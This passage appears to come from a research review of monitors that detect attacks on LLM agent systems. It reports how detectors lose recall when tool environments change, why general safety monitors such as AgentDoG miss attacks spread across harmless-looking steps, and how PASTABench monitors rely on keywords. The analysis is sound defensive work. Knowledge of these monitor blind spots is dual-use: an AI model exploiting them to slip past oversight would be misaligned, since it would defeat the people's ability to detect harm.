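### A threshold that does not transfer

The detector has another weakness, which appears when a defender trains it in one tool environment and uses it in another. Fernandez Arias and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged runs that were successful attacks) with recall $R$ (the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged):

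$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The F1 score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches nothing. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't get a good score by flagging everything. For example, the revised detector's early alarms had a precision of 48% and a recall of 99.5%, which gives an F1 of 0.65.

The table below shows F1 for the decision-tree classifier and for Qwen3-4B, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to read the logs directly. It also shows AUC, the ranking measure used in the BlindGuard tests, here comparing successful attacks with safe runs. These results use the original fragments.

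| Test | Decision trees: F1 | Decision trees: AUC | Fine-tuned model: F1 | Fine-tuned model: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both environments in training and test | 0.886 | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| New tasks, same environments | 0.891 | 0.983 | 0.849 | 0.988 |
| Trained on web services, tested on database | 0.000 | 0.864 | 0.531 | 0.886 |
| Trained on database, tested on web services | 0.647 | 0.896 | 0.639 | 0.951 |

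New tasks did little to weaken detection, but a new set of tools could make it fail almost completely. After training on the weather, news and geography services, the decision trees had an F1 of 0.000 on the database, so they caught essentially no successful attacks. However, they still ranked a successful attack above a safe run 86% of the time.

These two results are compatible because F1 depends on the threshold and the AUC does not. As an invented example, suppose safe runs score around 0.2 and attacks around 0.8 in the first environment, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them well. Ordinary tool results look different in the second environment, so safe runs score around 0.1 and attacks around 0.3. The attacks still rank higher than the safe runs, but none reaches 0.5, so the detector raises no alarm.

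A defender could probably recover much of the lost performance by choosing a new threshold from clean runs in the new environment, though Fernandez Arias and colleagues did not report testing this. The defender would have to choose the threshold again whenever a team's tools changed substantially.

The fine-tuned model performed better in the harder direction, though it took almost five hours to train, compared with seconds for the decision trees. Its advantage was less clear with the disguised fragments. Its F1 was 0.457 when transferred from the web services to the database, though its AUC was still 0.854. In the other direction, its F1 was 0.247 and its AUC 0.936.

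Training only on clean runs, as BlindGuard does with conversations, did not help here. Three standard anomaly detection methods had AUCs between 0.117 and 0.276 when moved from the web services to the database. Guessing would give 0.5, so the methods usually rated attacked runs as more normal than clean ones. One likely reason is that averaging over the whole run diluted the few unusual steps.

### Why general safety monitors failed

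A defender might prefer a monitor that looks for unsafe behaviour of any kind and needs no examples of this attack. Fernandez Arias and colleagues tried three. Two were small language models that they simply asked to judge each run. The third was the monitor from *AgentDoG* (2026), which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained on a large collection of safe and unsafe agent runs. These are the results in percent, with a rule that calls every run safe for comparison:

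| Monitor | Accuracy | Successful attacks flagged | Flagged runs that were successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 79.4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3 | 56.3 | 18.6 |
| AgentDoG | 25.9 | 93.2 | 20.9 |

None of the detectors was as accurate as calling every run safe. AgentDoG caught most of the attacks only because it flagged almost everything, including about 91% of the safe runs. Successful attacks made up 20.6% of all runs and 20.9% of the ones it flagged, so a flagged run was barely more likely to contain a successful attack than a run picked at random.

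Fernandez Arias and colleagues explain that these monitors look for misbehaving agents, and no agent misbehaves in this attack. AgentDoG's training supports this explanation, because its developers accepted an example as unsafe only if the agent visibly went wrong after the risk appeared, for instance by abandoning its task, trusting contaminated information or misusing a tool. An agent that receives a fragment and continues its work shows little sign of any of these failures.

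The explanation shows why AgentDoG could not tell attacked runs from clean ones, but not why it flagged nearly all of them. A monitor shown only normal behaviour should not have raised alarms. AgentDoG may have reacted to something unfamiliar in the logs of a multi-agent system, but the study did not investigate this.

AgentDoG's failure also shows that reading a whole run is not enough. It examines every step, but it defines an unsafe run as one with at least one unsafe step. This excludes cases like the credentials and the email, where each step is acceptable and only the combination does harm. A later version, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), still judges complete runs, but Fernandez Arias and colleagues did not test it.

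Judging a run after it has finished is also too late to prevent harm. *StepSafe* (2026) criticises existing monitors because their training labels omit when a risk first becomes visible and the last step at which stopping the agent would still help. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, marked both points in 1,139 simulated runs and asked 16 models to stop each run between those points and name the risk. The best model, GPT-4o, did both in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models stopped too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. The hazards were ordinary, such as an agent deleting important files, and the test did not include the newest models.

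Sun and colleagues also found that monitors relied on superficial cues. Smaller models often stopped a run as soon as a word such as "payment" appeared, even when the payment was legitimate. They often missed dangers that came without obvious warning words, such as a sterilising machine set too hot.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the warning words with neutral ones in all the runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from stopping too early to stopping at the right time in 115 runs, while the open model QwQ-32B did so in only 27. They conclude that the open models depend more on keywords. The results could equally support the opposite conclusion, because a model that stopped early because of the keywords should improve most when they are removed. Counting the correct stops each model lost after the change would help settle the question.
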